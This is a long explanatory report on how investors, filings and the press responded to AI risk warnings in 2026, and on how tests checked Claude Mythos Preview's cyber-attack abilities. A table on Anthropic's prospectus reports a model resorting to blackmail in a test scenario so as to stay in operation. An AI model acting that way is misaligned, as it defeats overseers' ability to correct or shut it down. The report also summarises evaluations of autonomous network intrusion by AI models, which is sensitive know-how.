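Others doubted that a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank thought companies were unlikely to hold back while their rivals pushed ahead, and Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecast that AI spending would exceed $1.2 trillion by 2027. Both sides were judging whether companies would slow down, which an investor could do without deciding whether Amodei was right about the danger.

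Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 financial crisis, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". AI shares could fall whether investors believed him or Amodei, because developers would need fewer chips and data centres than investors expected if their growth was already slowing or if they followed Amodei's advice.

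Because of the weekend, Amodei's essay, the support for it, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 all reached the market on Monday morning. The timing of the price moves therefore cannot separate the essay's effect from that of the other news. The threat report is a less likely cause, since investors could have sold on the Thursday or Friday if it had alarmed them.

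By 18 September the Nasdaq composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq 100, was still up 13% for the year, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Nvidia was up 18% and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices was up 155%. So the sell-off had removed only a small part of the sector's gains, though these figures do not show whether the shares had returned to their level before the essay.

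### Other reasons for the falls

Each date had other news that could have moved the same shares.

| Date | Wider market | Other news | AI products and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | S&P 500 down 1.7% | Iran war and oil prices; weak consumer sentiment; court ruling in Anthropic's favour | Claude Code Security in February; a new security product from Databricks |
| 9 April | Up | Mixed analyst opinions on Zscaler; profit-taking after a rise | Repeated announcements by Anthropic and others |
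| 14 September | Nasdaq 100 down 1.2–1.7% | Bond yields at multi-year highs; debt-funded AI spending; OpenAI's decision not to list; opposition to data centres | Cheaper Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 |

Some of the other news on these days could have strengthened the effect of a warning. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* that a federal judge temporarily blocked the Trump administration's ban on Anthropic on the night of the Mythos leak. Being able to sell to the government again made Anthropic a more serious competitor, and investors learned of its new model within hours of the ruling. 24/7 Wall St. also mentioned CrowdStrike's revenue forecast, which was lower than investors had expected.

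Interest rates matter most for the September episode. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive, so they could reduce AI investment even if nobody had warned about AI risks. Ivan Feinseth of Tigress Financial told ABC News he was concerned about both borrowing costs and regulation.

The wider market is also a less useful comparison in September than in March. AI companies make up a large part of the Nasdaq 100, so a warning that hurts them also pulls down the index. Subtracting the index's fall from Nvidia's would remove some of the warning's effect.

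### How the developers fared

Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed their shares, so none of these sell-offs is direct evidence of what investors thought of either company. Their listing plans provide some evidence, though they made opposite decisions after giving similar warnings.

Anthropic continued with its plans to go public. On 27 March, as shares in security companies fell, Oreskovic's newsletter noted that Anthropic was exploring a listing in the fourth quarter. In September, days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, Reuters reported that the company still expected to list in October and was discussing an early investment by Nvidia. It listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

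By then, investors had heard Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, seen the government force Fable 5 off the market and read Amodei's essay, but there were still buyers. The warnings may have raised the valuation by advertising the product, or reduced it from an even higher figure, and it is impossible to tell which from a single price.

Altman cited safety when he ruled out a listing for OpenAI in 2026. If OpenAI gave up money it could easily have raised, the decision is evidence that he believed his own warning. But a company with slowing growth might also postpone a listing to avoid a disappointing price, which is roughly what Burry suspected. Reuters noted that competition from cheaper Chinese models could force both OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices.

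Revenue would be a better test of Burry's claim than either valuation, because slower growth should show up in sales even while investors remain enthusiastic. It is a weaker test of whether warnings attract customers, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, so most of its revenue that spring presumably came from models the warning did not cover.

The fall of up to 13.2% in SoftBank's share price is the closest sign of how investors judged OpenAI, but it has the same ambiguity. A listing would have made SoftBank's stake in OpenAI easier to value and sell, so SoftBank's shareholders could have sold because Altman had postponed the listing, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

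## Statistical studies of markets and company filings

Each of the 2026 sell-offs had several possible causes, and studying a single day in detail cannot separate them. Economists try to isolate the effect of one type of event by subtracting the whole market's movement and averaging over many similar events. They have done this for AI model releases, but not specifically for risk reports. Other researchers have checked whether companies disclose AI dangers in their legal filings, which would make investors less dependent on the news.

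### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around a dated event with the return expected without it. From several months of earlier prices, the researcher estimates two numbers. Beta is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha is its average daily return when the market stays still. Then, for each day:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

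Suppose a share has an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.2, and it falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. Its expected return is −1.2%, so its abnormal return is −4.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of several days. If the share does 1 percentage point better than expected the next day, the two-day total is −3.8%. A longer window includes slow reactions to the news, but also more reactions to unrelated news.

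Whether −4.8% is unusual depends on how much the share's daily abnormal returns usually vary. If their standard deviation is 2%, the fall is 2.4 standard deviations and would rarely happen by chance. If it is 4%, the fall is 1.2 standard deviations, which is fairly common.

A fall across a whole industry is weaker evidence than the same number of independent falls, because shares in the industry respond to the same news. Suppose twenty security companies fall by an average of 2% more than expected, and each has a standard deviation of 2%. If their abnormal returns were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.45%, and a fall that large would be very unlikely by chance. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.4%, and the fall is unremarkable. The twenty companies then provide about as much information as two independent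 ones, and at a correlation of 0.8 they provide little more than one. The three sell-offs of 2026 are therefore close to three observations, regardless of how many share prices reporters listed.

### Shares that move with AI use

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover about 2% of current global use. The paper combines weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure of AI use, and estimates how closely each company's share price followed that measure.

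When a leading developer released a model, the shares that tracked AI use most closely returned 1.7 percentage points more over five days than those that tracked it least. The difference was significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. After adjustment for standard influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

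Some of the five-day gap of 1.7 points would probably have appeared without any release. In weeks when no leading developer released a model, the high-exposure shares still did better by about 0.34 points, a fifth of that gap. The sample also covers an unusual period of rapid growth, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more technically skilled than most users.

Public attention to AI does not seem to explain the general pattern. When Borri and colleagues controlled for Google searches about AI, the high-exposure shares still led by about 0.69 points a week, compared with 0.60 without the adjustment. But the test covers the whole period, and searches are only a rough substitute for news coverage.

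The study provides little evidence of how investors react to warnings, because developers usually publish the benchmark scores, price and system card on the same day. If a better product adds 3% to the share price and a warning in the card takes off 1%, the researcher sees a 2% rise. A weaker product with no warning could produce the same rise. Every study that measures share-price changes around release dates has this problem.

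### Bond yields and the end of the world

Long-term interest rates might show whether investors expect AI to cause extinction or enormous abundance. Either belief gives people little reason to save, so in theory it should push those rates up. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around the releases of leading models.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that the falls in yields were puzzlingly large. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases would have lowered yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Nearly all of those models were closed, meaning that their developers kept their inner workings private. Björkegren added open models, bringing the total to 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025.

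Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

Each window ran from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. With 47 such windows in about three years, a typical day falls into two of them. Björkegren dealt with the overlap by estimating a separate effect for each position in the window:

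change in yield on a day = general trend + the effects of all releases whose windows include that day + random error

A day that comes three days after one release and ten days before another therefore counts towards both estimates. This works only if the effects add together and developers choose their release dates independently of other news that moves yields, such as the Federal Reserve interest rate decision that usually falls within a window of 31 trading days.

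The firmest results are the difference between open and closed models and the fall around closed ones. The rise around open models was sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend. Björkegren found no meaningful difference by a model's performance, its closeness to the best available model, or whether forecasters had changed their predicted dates for human-level AI. This counts against the idea that the bond market was reacting to danger, because if it were, the most capable models should have had the largest effects.

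Open models might still worry investors more because users can remove their safeguards. But they might also spread the benefits of AI more widely, or lead companies to borrow to run their own models. Expecting extinction and expecting abundance should both raise yields, so even a perfect study of bonds could not show whether investors were fearful or optimistic.

### When the price moves a week late

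The two best-known market reactions to Chinese models came at different speeds, so a study's results can depend heavily on the window over which it measures price changes. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, prices reacted almost immediately.

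| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not available | −35.1% |

A study that covered only the day of R1's release and the day after would have missed the reaction. The delay resembles the EntreMed case, in which the shares jumped months after the results were public. But the R1 case is weaker evidence that coverage alone moves prices, because the outside analyses and popularity figures were partly new information.

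Investors were also acting on a developer's own claims. Taboga attributes the fall in chip shares to DeepSeek's statement that it had trained R1 very cheaply, which suggested that the industry would need fewer chips. DeepSeek reported most of the cost figures itself, and later analyses cast doubt on them. Kimi K3 came with no similar claim and cost about as much as its rivals, and other Chinese developers that sold competing models had the heaviest losses.

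These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, and the difference could be large. If Nvidia had an alpha of 0 and a beta of 2, the fall in the S&P 500 would explain 3 points of its loss each time, leaving an abnormal return of −14.0% for DeepSeek R1 but only −1.6% for Kimi K3. Both windows fell in earnings season, and the second also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the models' effects could even have been larger than the falls, since other news may have pushed prices up as well as down.

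Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied the method to announcements about what AI agents can do, including one on 24 February 2026. Over a three-day window, prices changed unevenly across groups of companies. Gong also measured abnormal trading volume, the amount of trading beyond a share's usual level.

Trading volume is a useful addition because it can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in prices, such as over whether a new model will help security companies or replace them. But Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and 24 February came only two trading days after Anthropic's code-scanning tool set off a sell-off in security shares, so the window may have captured some of the reaction to that tool.

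### Whether news about AI risk carries a price

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, started from news coverage instead of releases. Of 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 contained words related to both AI and risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

A statistical program sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics according to the words they shared. Shen kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk and matched them to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used list of AI dangers. Only four categories had enough matching news to give a daily measure:

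- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news. A risk is "priced" if shares more exposed to it earn different average returns, because investors want compensation for holding them.

Only news about misinformation was reliably priced into shares. Shares that rose most with this news beat those that rose least by 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjustment, or roughly 6% a year. The result held for the years before ChatGPT and in all 30 versions of the main test, which varied the estimation period, the adjustments and the treatment of industries. Because these versions used the same data, they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate studies would be, but they make it unlikely that the result depends on a single favorable choice of method.

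Shen read the articles behind the largest peaks in misinformation news and found that most were about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so the "misinformation" label is misleading. Shen concludes that the measure tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors want a higher return on shares that do badly when policy is unclear. If Shen is right, shareholders care about what governments will do about AI, and the result isn't evidence that they worry about false information itself.

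The study could not directly test whether investors price dangerous capabilities, because these belong to the Repository's category for AI safety and failures, which did not produce a usable measure. The nearest substitute is malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and weapons, and it was not reliably priced. Investors may have ignored these dangers, or the *Journal* may have written too little about them for an effect to show. The second explanation fits Allaham and colleagues' finding that news up to 2024 seldom covered existential risk. The study's articles also stop in December 2025, before Mythos, Fable 5 and the breach of Hugging Face.

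### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If investors could learn from these filings what had gone wrong with companies' AI systems, news coverage would matter less.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found that companies rarely disclose AI incidents in their filings. Of 1,389 incidents from a public database, they could match 307 to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident.

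| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Only general language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The few incidents that appeared tended to have cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, the self-driving car business of General Motors. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to appear than minor ones, but with only seven cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

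Chincholikar and Chawla registered their plan in advance. They checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, and found nothing they had missed. They stress that the companies may have had no duty to report these incidents. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and a minor failure at a company of that size may well be immaterial to its shareholders. The database draws on media reports, so the public could already have read about the incidents in the news, but an investor who relied on filings would have missed nearly all of them.

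In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a much milder result. They matched 1,901 incidents to company filings from before and after each one, and checked whether the filings disclosed the same type of risk, not the incident itself. Companies had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident in 44.5% of cases, and at neither time in 50%.

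The two results differ mainly because they use different definitions of disclosure. In Chincholikar and Chawla's data, filings disclosed 2% of incidents if they had to mention the incident or its legal consequences, 30% if general language about both the technology and the harm was enough, and 93% if general language about either one was enough. News stories about how much companies disclose could accurately cite any of these figures, depending on the definition they use.

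Filings cover dangers to the company much better than dangers to other people. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections. AI models did most of the coding for the study, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study by Jiang and others in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. The filing may have prepared investors for bad news. Researchers running an event study of warnings should therefore check what each company had said before, or they may wrongly conclude that investors didn't believe a warning when they already knew about the risk.

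Companies also say little about the dangers that system cards concentrate on. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including annual reports and statements of AI principles. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Almost none of the 200 mentioned dangerous capabilities, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked them among the most severe risks. Even among developers of general-purpose AI, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, while 85% acknowledged discrimination.

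Saeri and colleagues collected the documents in early 2026, before the Mythos announcement, and their sample excluded Anthropic and OpenAI because neither was publicly listed. Companies may have become more forthcoming since then, but experience with other risks suggests that they need outside pressure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) that companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks in their filings until regulators forced them to be more open.

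### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's listing was the first chance to compare a developer's system cards with a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and released the public version on 26 October. OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

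Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of danger. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but seldom for listing one too many, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Because safe and dangerous companies issue these warnings at nearly the same rate, the warnings should hardly change a reader's estimate of how dangerous a company is.

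Legal liability makes reassurance more believable in a prospectus than in a launch post, but Anthropic's prospectus offered little reassurance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company would not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate or that it would recognise every capability it should restrict.

The prospectus and the system cards describe some of the same dangers in different ways:

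| Subject | Anthropic's risk reports | Prospectus, as quoted in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | An 84% rate in one invented scenario with two options | Models could engage in "blackmail" to stay in operation |
| Catastrophic risk | A rating for each kind of danger, such as "low" for misalignment | Advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
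| Espionage campaign of 2025 | About 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions | About 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions |
| Rapid progress in AI research | Whether AI has doubled the company's pace of development | Models could improve too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them |
| Accidents at other developers | Mostly outside a card's scope | Could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict regulation |

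A system card mainly describes what a model might do to the world, while a prospectus describes how that would affect the company. The last row matters most to shareholders. Anthropic told them they could lose money because of a competitor's accident, however careful Anthropic itself was.

NDTV Profit's headline about Anthropic's IPO prospectus mentioned "AI-Led Extinction", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* asked what could possibly go wrong. CBS News also wrote that Anthropic's own technology could pose existential risks, but left out the prospectus's condition about safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* kept a different condition, that the danger arises if AI systems are misused or given a high degree of autonomy.

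By contrast, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company had played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought that Anthropic treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere, whereas reporters were comparing it with other companies' prospectuses. His complaint is reasonable, because a reader of the prospectus learns that a model might resort to blackmail but would need the system card to judge how serious that risk is.

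Investors bought the shares anyway, which does not prove that they disbelieved the warnings. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question in September of how lawyers would word such a risk, but the wording may hardly matter to investors. If AI kills everyone, those who avoided Anthropic's shares will be no better off than those who bought them, so even someone who puts the chance at 10% has no financial reason to pay less. Share prices can reflect fear of lawsuits, bans and lost customers, but they are nearly useless for measuring how likely investors think extinction is.

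### A study that dates the warnings

To measure the effect of warnings, researchers would need to treat the publication of each risk report as the event to study. They would record the minute it came out, rate how alarming it was without having seen any prices, and count the news stories about it each hour. They would also need a control group of similarly capable models released without a new warning.

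In a hypothetical example, shares in cybersecurity companies have an average abnormal return of −3.0% when a developer releases a model with a cyber warning, and −2.2% when it releases a similar model without one. Fear of competition should affect both returns similarly, so the difference of −0.8 percentage points would reflect the warning and the coverage it attracted.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect with daily prices. If the abnormal return on a basket of security shares has a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the researchers would need about 55 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. No developer has issued close to 55 cyber warnings. With exact release times, the researchers could use a window of an hour or two, in which the standard deviation might be 0.5%, and they would need only about seven releases of each kind. But a short window would miss a slow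 reaction like the one to DeepSeek R1, so they should commit to both a short and a long window in advance.

Researchers could separate the effect of news coverage from that of the system card by comparing price changes before and after the first stories, which often appear hours after the card. Changes before the stories would reflect how investors reacted to the card alone. If prices moved again when the stories appeared, and the stories contained no new information, the coverage would be the likely cause. This test could fail if developers briefed reporters early, because the card and the stories would then come out together.

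Anthropic's shares could eventually provide the most direct evidence. Until November 2026, the closest substitute for either company's share price was a thinly traded futures contract on cryptocurrency exchanges, which Taboga used with some caution. Event studies often use about 120 trading days of data to estimate a share's alpha and beta, so researchers could start measuring how investors respond to Anthropic's system cards in about May 2027.

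## Checking the warnings against what happened later

Share prices and official meetings show how people reacted to a warning, but not whether it was right. To judge that, researchers have to compare the warning with later evidence about the danger, and then check the news coverage against both. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case to study because government testers, rival models and an economist's study have since provided evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's own claims.

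### Four kinds of distortion

Coverage distorts a risk when it gives readers a picture that differs systematically from the one the full evidence supports. It can do this in four ways, and each can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

| Kind | What readers may get wrong | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Independent tests and real incidents prove consistently milder, or worse, than the articles implied |
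| Likelihood | How often it would happen | Readers' estimates differ from the rate in ordinary use |
| Attention | Which dangers exist | The space each danger gets does not match the harm it does or could do |
| Timing | How soon it would happen | Events come consistently earlier, or later, than the articles implied |

One bad headline does not prove that coverage as a whole is skewed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across the press. A mistaken warning does not prove it either. If reporters accurately quote a developer that is wrong, readers are misinformed, but the error is the developer's.

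### What the British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results six days after the launch. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

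These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

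The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the part that used ordinary IT.

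Willison (2026) wrote that the results backed up Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws. The results do support those claims for staged targets, but AISI's simulations did not test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found unknown flaws in software experts had examined for decades. The breach of Hugging Face in July showed that OpenAI's models, at least, could get into a working company's systems.

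Headlines about the same test gave different impressions of how serious the results were. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the main limitation, that the networks were weakly defended. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* left it out and quoted a word that does not appear in AISI's post, although an official may have used it elsewhere. AISI had called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

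### How soon other models matched it

Anthropic's Logan Graham expected competitors to need six to 18 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use the model.

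However, AISI's April test used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to tell the models apart on The Last Ones, since two equally good models could differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

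Larger tests show a clearer gap. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage of an attack. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws and counts only complete attacks. The scores in the table come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The table includes GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

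| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 April, chosen organisations | 23 April, public | 16 June, public |
| The Last Ones completed | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Stalled partway on average |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| ExploitGym successes | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | Not available |

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests into one index. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The margins of error are wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore matched the results that AISI first published, but probably not the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

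Open-weight models matter more for the warning, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the unusually large jump in April, and it had not yet tested Kimi K3.

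### Whether older models could find the same flaws

Some critics argued that Mythos Preview did little that existing models could not do. AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-hunting, gave eight models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including small ones. Another company, Vidoc Security, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder covered both efforts in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. That headline exaggerated how reassuring the findings were, since the article noted that neither company disputed the model's overall performance.

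AISLE's test did not require models to search a whole program for flaws. A model that recognises a flaw in a short extract may also raise false alarms about thousands of harmless extracts. In an invented example, a program consists of 10,000 extracts, ten of which contain a serious flaw. Two models both find all ten, so a test on those ten alone would score them equally. But one model also flags 5% of the harmless extracts, while the other flags 0.1%. The first produces about 510 reports and the second about 20. If a programmer needs two hours to check each report, the first model's reports take about 1,020 hours to check and the second's about 40.

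The criticism from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is harder to answer because here the model had to search real code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find. This one case suggests that earlier AI was already good at finding flaws, but it is weak evidence about less carefully checked software.

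Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free usage, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models. AISI's results also improved as it let the model process more text, which costs more.

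Both sides can be partly right. The critics have good evidence that the ability to find flaws was not new, but Anthropic also has good evidence that its model was much better at turning them into attacks. Even if the model's main advantage in searching for flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms, that could matter a great deal to a company with few people to check reports.

### The Glasswing study

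In a November 2026 study, Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 organisations with access to the model with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. The 13 were Anthropic, its 11 named launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The data are publicly disclosed software flaws from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch.

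The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Its basic equation is:

log(1 + flaws a firm disclosed that month) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + β × access to Mythos + random error

The first term removes lasting differences between companies, such as size, and the second removes changes that affect everyone. β is then the effect of access, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, so access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. Glasswing organisations had disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before they had access, and by that estimate access added roughly 36 a month for each organisation.

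Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The number of published flaws found by the organisations' own teams rose from about four per organisation each month before access to 32 afterwards. The organisations do not seem to have been clearing a backlog, since the typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. When Mosk repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the launch caused the rise.

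The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. The abstract mentions Chinese and Russian firms, but the nine Russian firms add only ten flaws and hardly affect the result. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the Glasswing organisations' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence is weaker. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access, so it misses the months with the largest effects. The 26 companies could also use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's public models. "More than doubled" therefore describes the advantage over companies without any of Anthropic's models, and the extra benefit over the best public models may be smaller. However, the effect remained when Mosk adjusted for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

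Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had specialised in the Glasswing organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software outside China. They seem to have moved to code where they faced less competition, which may have spread some of the benefit. But they were already reporting fewer Glasswing flaws during 2025, so Mythos may not have caused all of the fall.

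### What happened to attacks

Publishing more flaws could help attackers, who can read the disclosures and target anyone who has not installed the fix. Mosk therefore checked how many of the flaws attackers later used. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the Glasswing organisations' earlier rate in brackets. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison group | Exploited within one month | Exploited within three months | Already exploited when published |
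|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | −0.9 (1.4%)* | −0.8 (1.7%) | −0.8 (1.2%)* |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies | −0.6 (1.6%) | −1.2 (1.9%)* | −0.9 (1.4%)* |

The drop of 0.9 points from 1.4% is about two thirds, but attackers exploited as many flaws as before. Before the launch, the 13 organisations disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds to about 630 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0%.

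Mosk himself calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established" and attributes it to dilution by flaws that attackers were not using. His abstract makes a stronger claim, that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That may be true, but the study cannot show that attackers would ever have found those flaws. A reporter who relied on the abstract could easily write that Mythos had cut cyberattacks by two thirds.

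Mosk acknowledges other limits. Anthropic chose the participants, most of which are much larger than the Chinese companies. The Chinese companies also disclose flaws under stricter national rules. He could count only disclosed flaws, not all those that exist or that companies have found. He can rule out a doubling of attacks, but too few flaws were exploited to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but he could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

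Unfixed flaws may be the larger problem. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that the main constraint is now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that companies tend to put off fixes that require redesigning their software, which often address the flaws most useful to attackers. It cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The typical time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

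The Glasswing study supports Anthropic's capability warning because some of the world's best-resourced software companies suddenly disclosed many more serious flaws in their own code, which they had searched for years. The study cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, because attackers did not have it. After a general release, attackers could have searched the same code at the same time, and the outcome would have depended on whether they could build attacks faster than companies could write fixes and customers could install them.

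### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning can look false in hindsight if it led people to take precautions that prevented the harm. For example, programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug by correcting the way software stored dates. Few important systems failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs succeeded or the danger was exaggerated.

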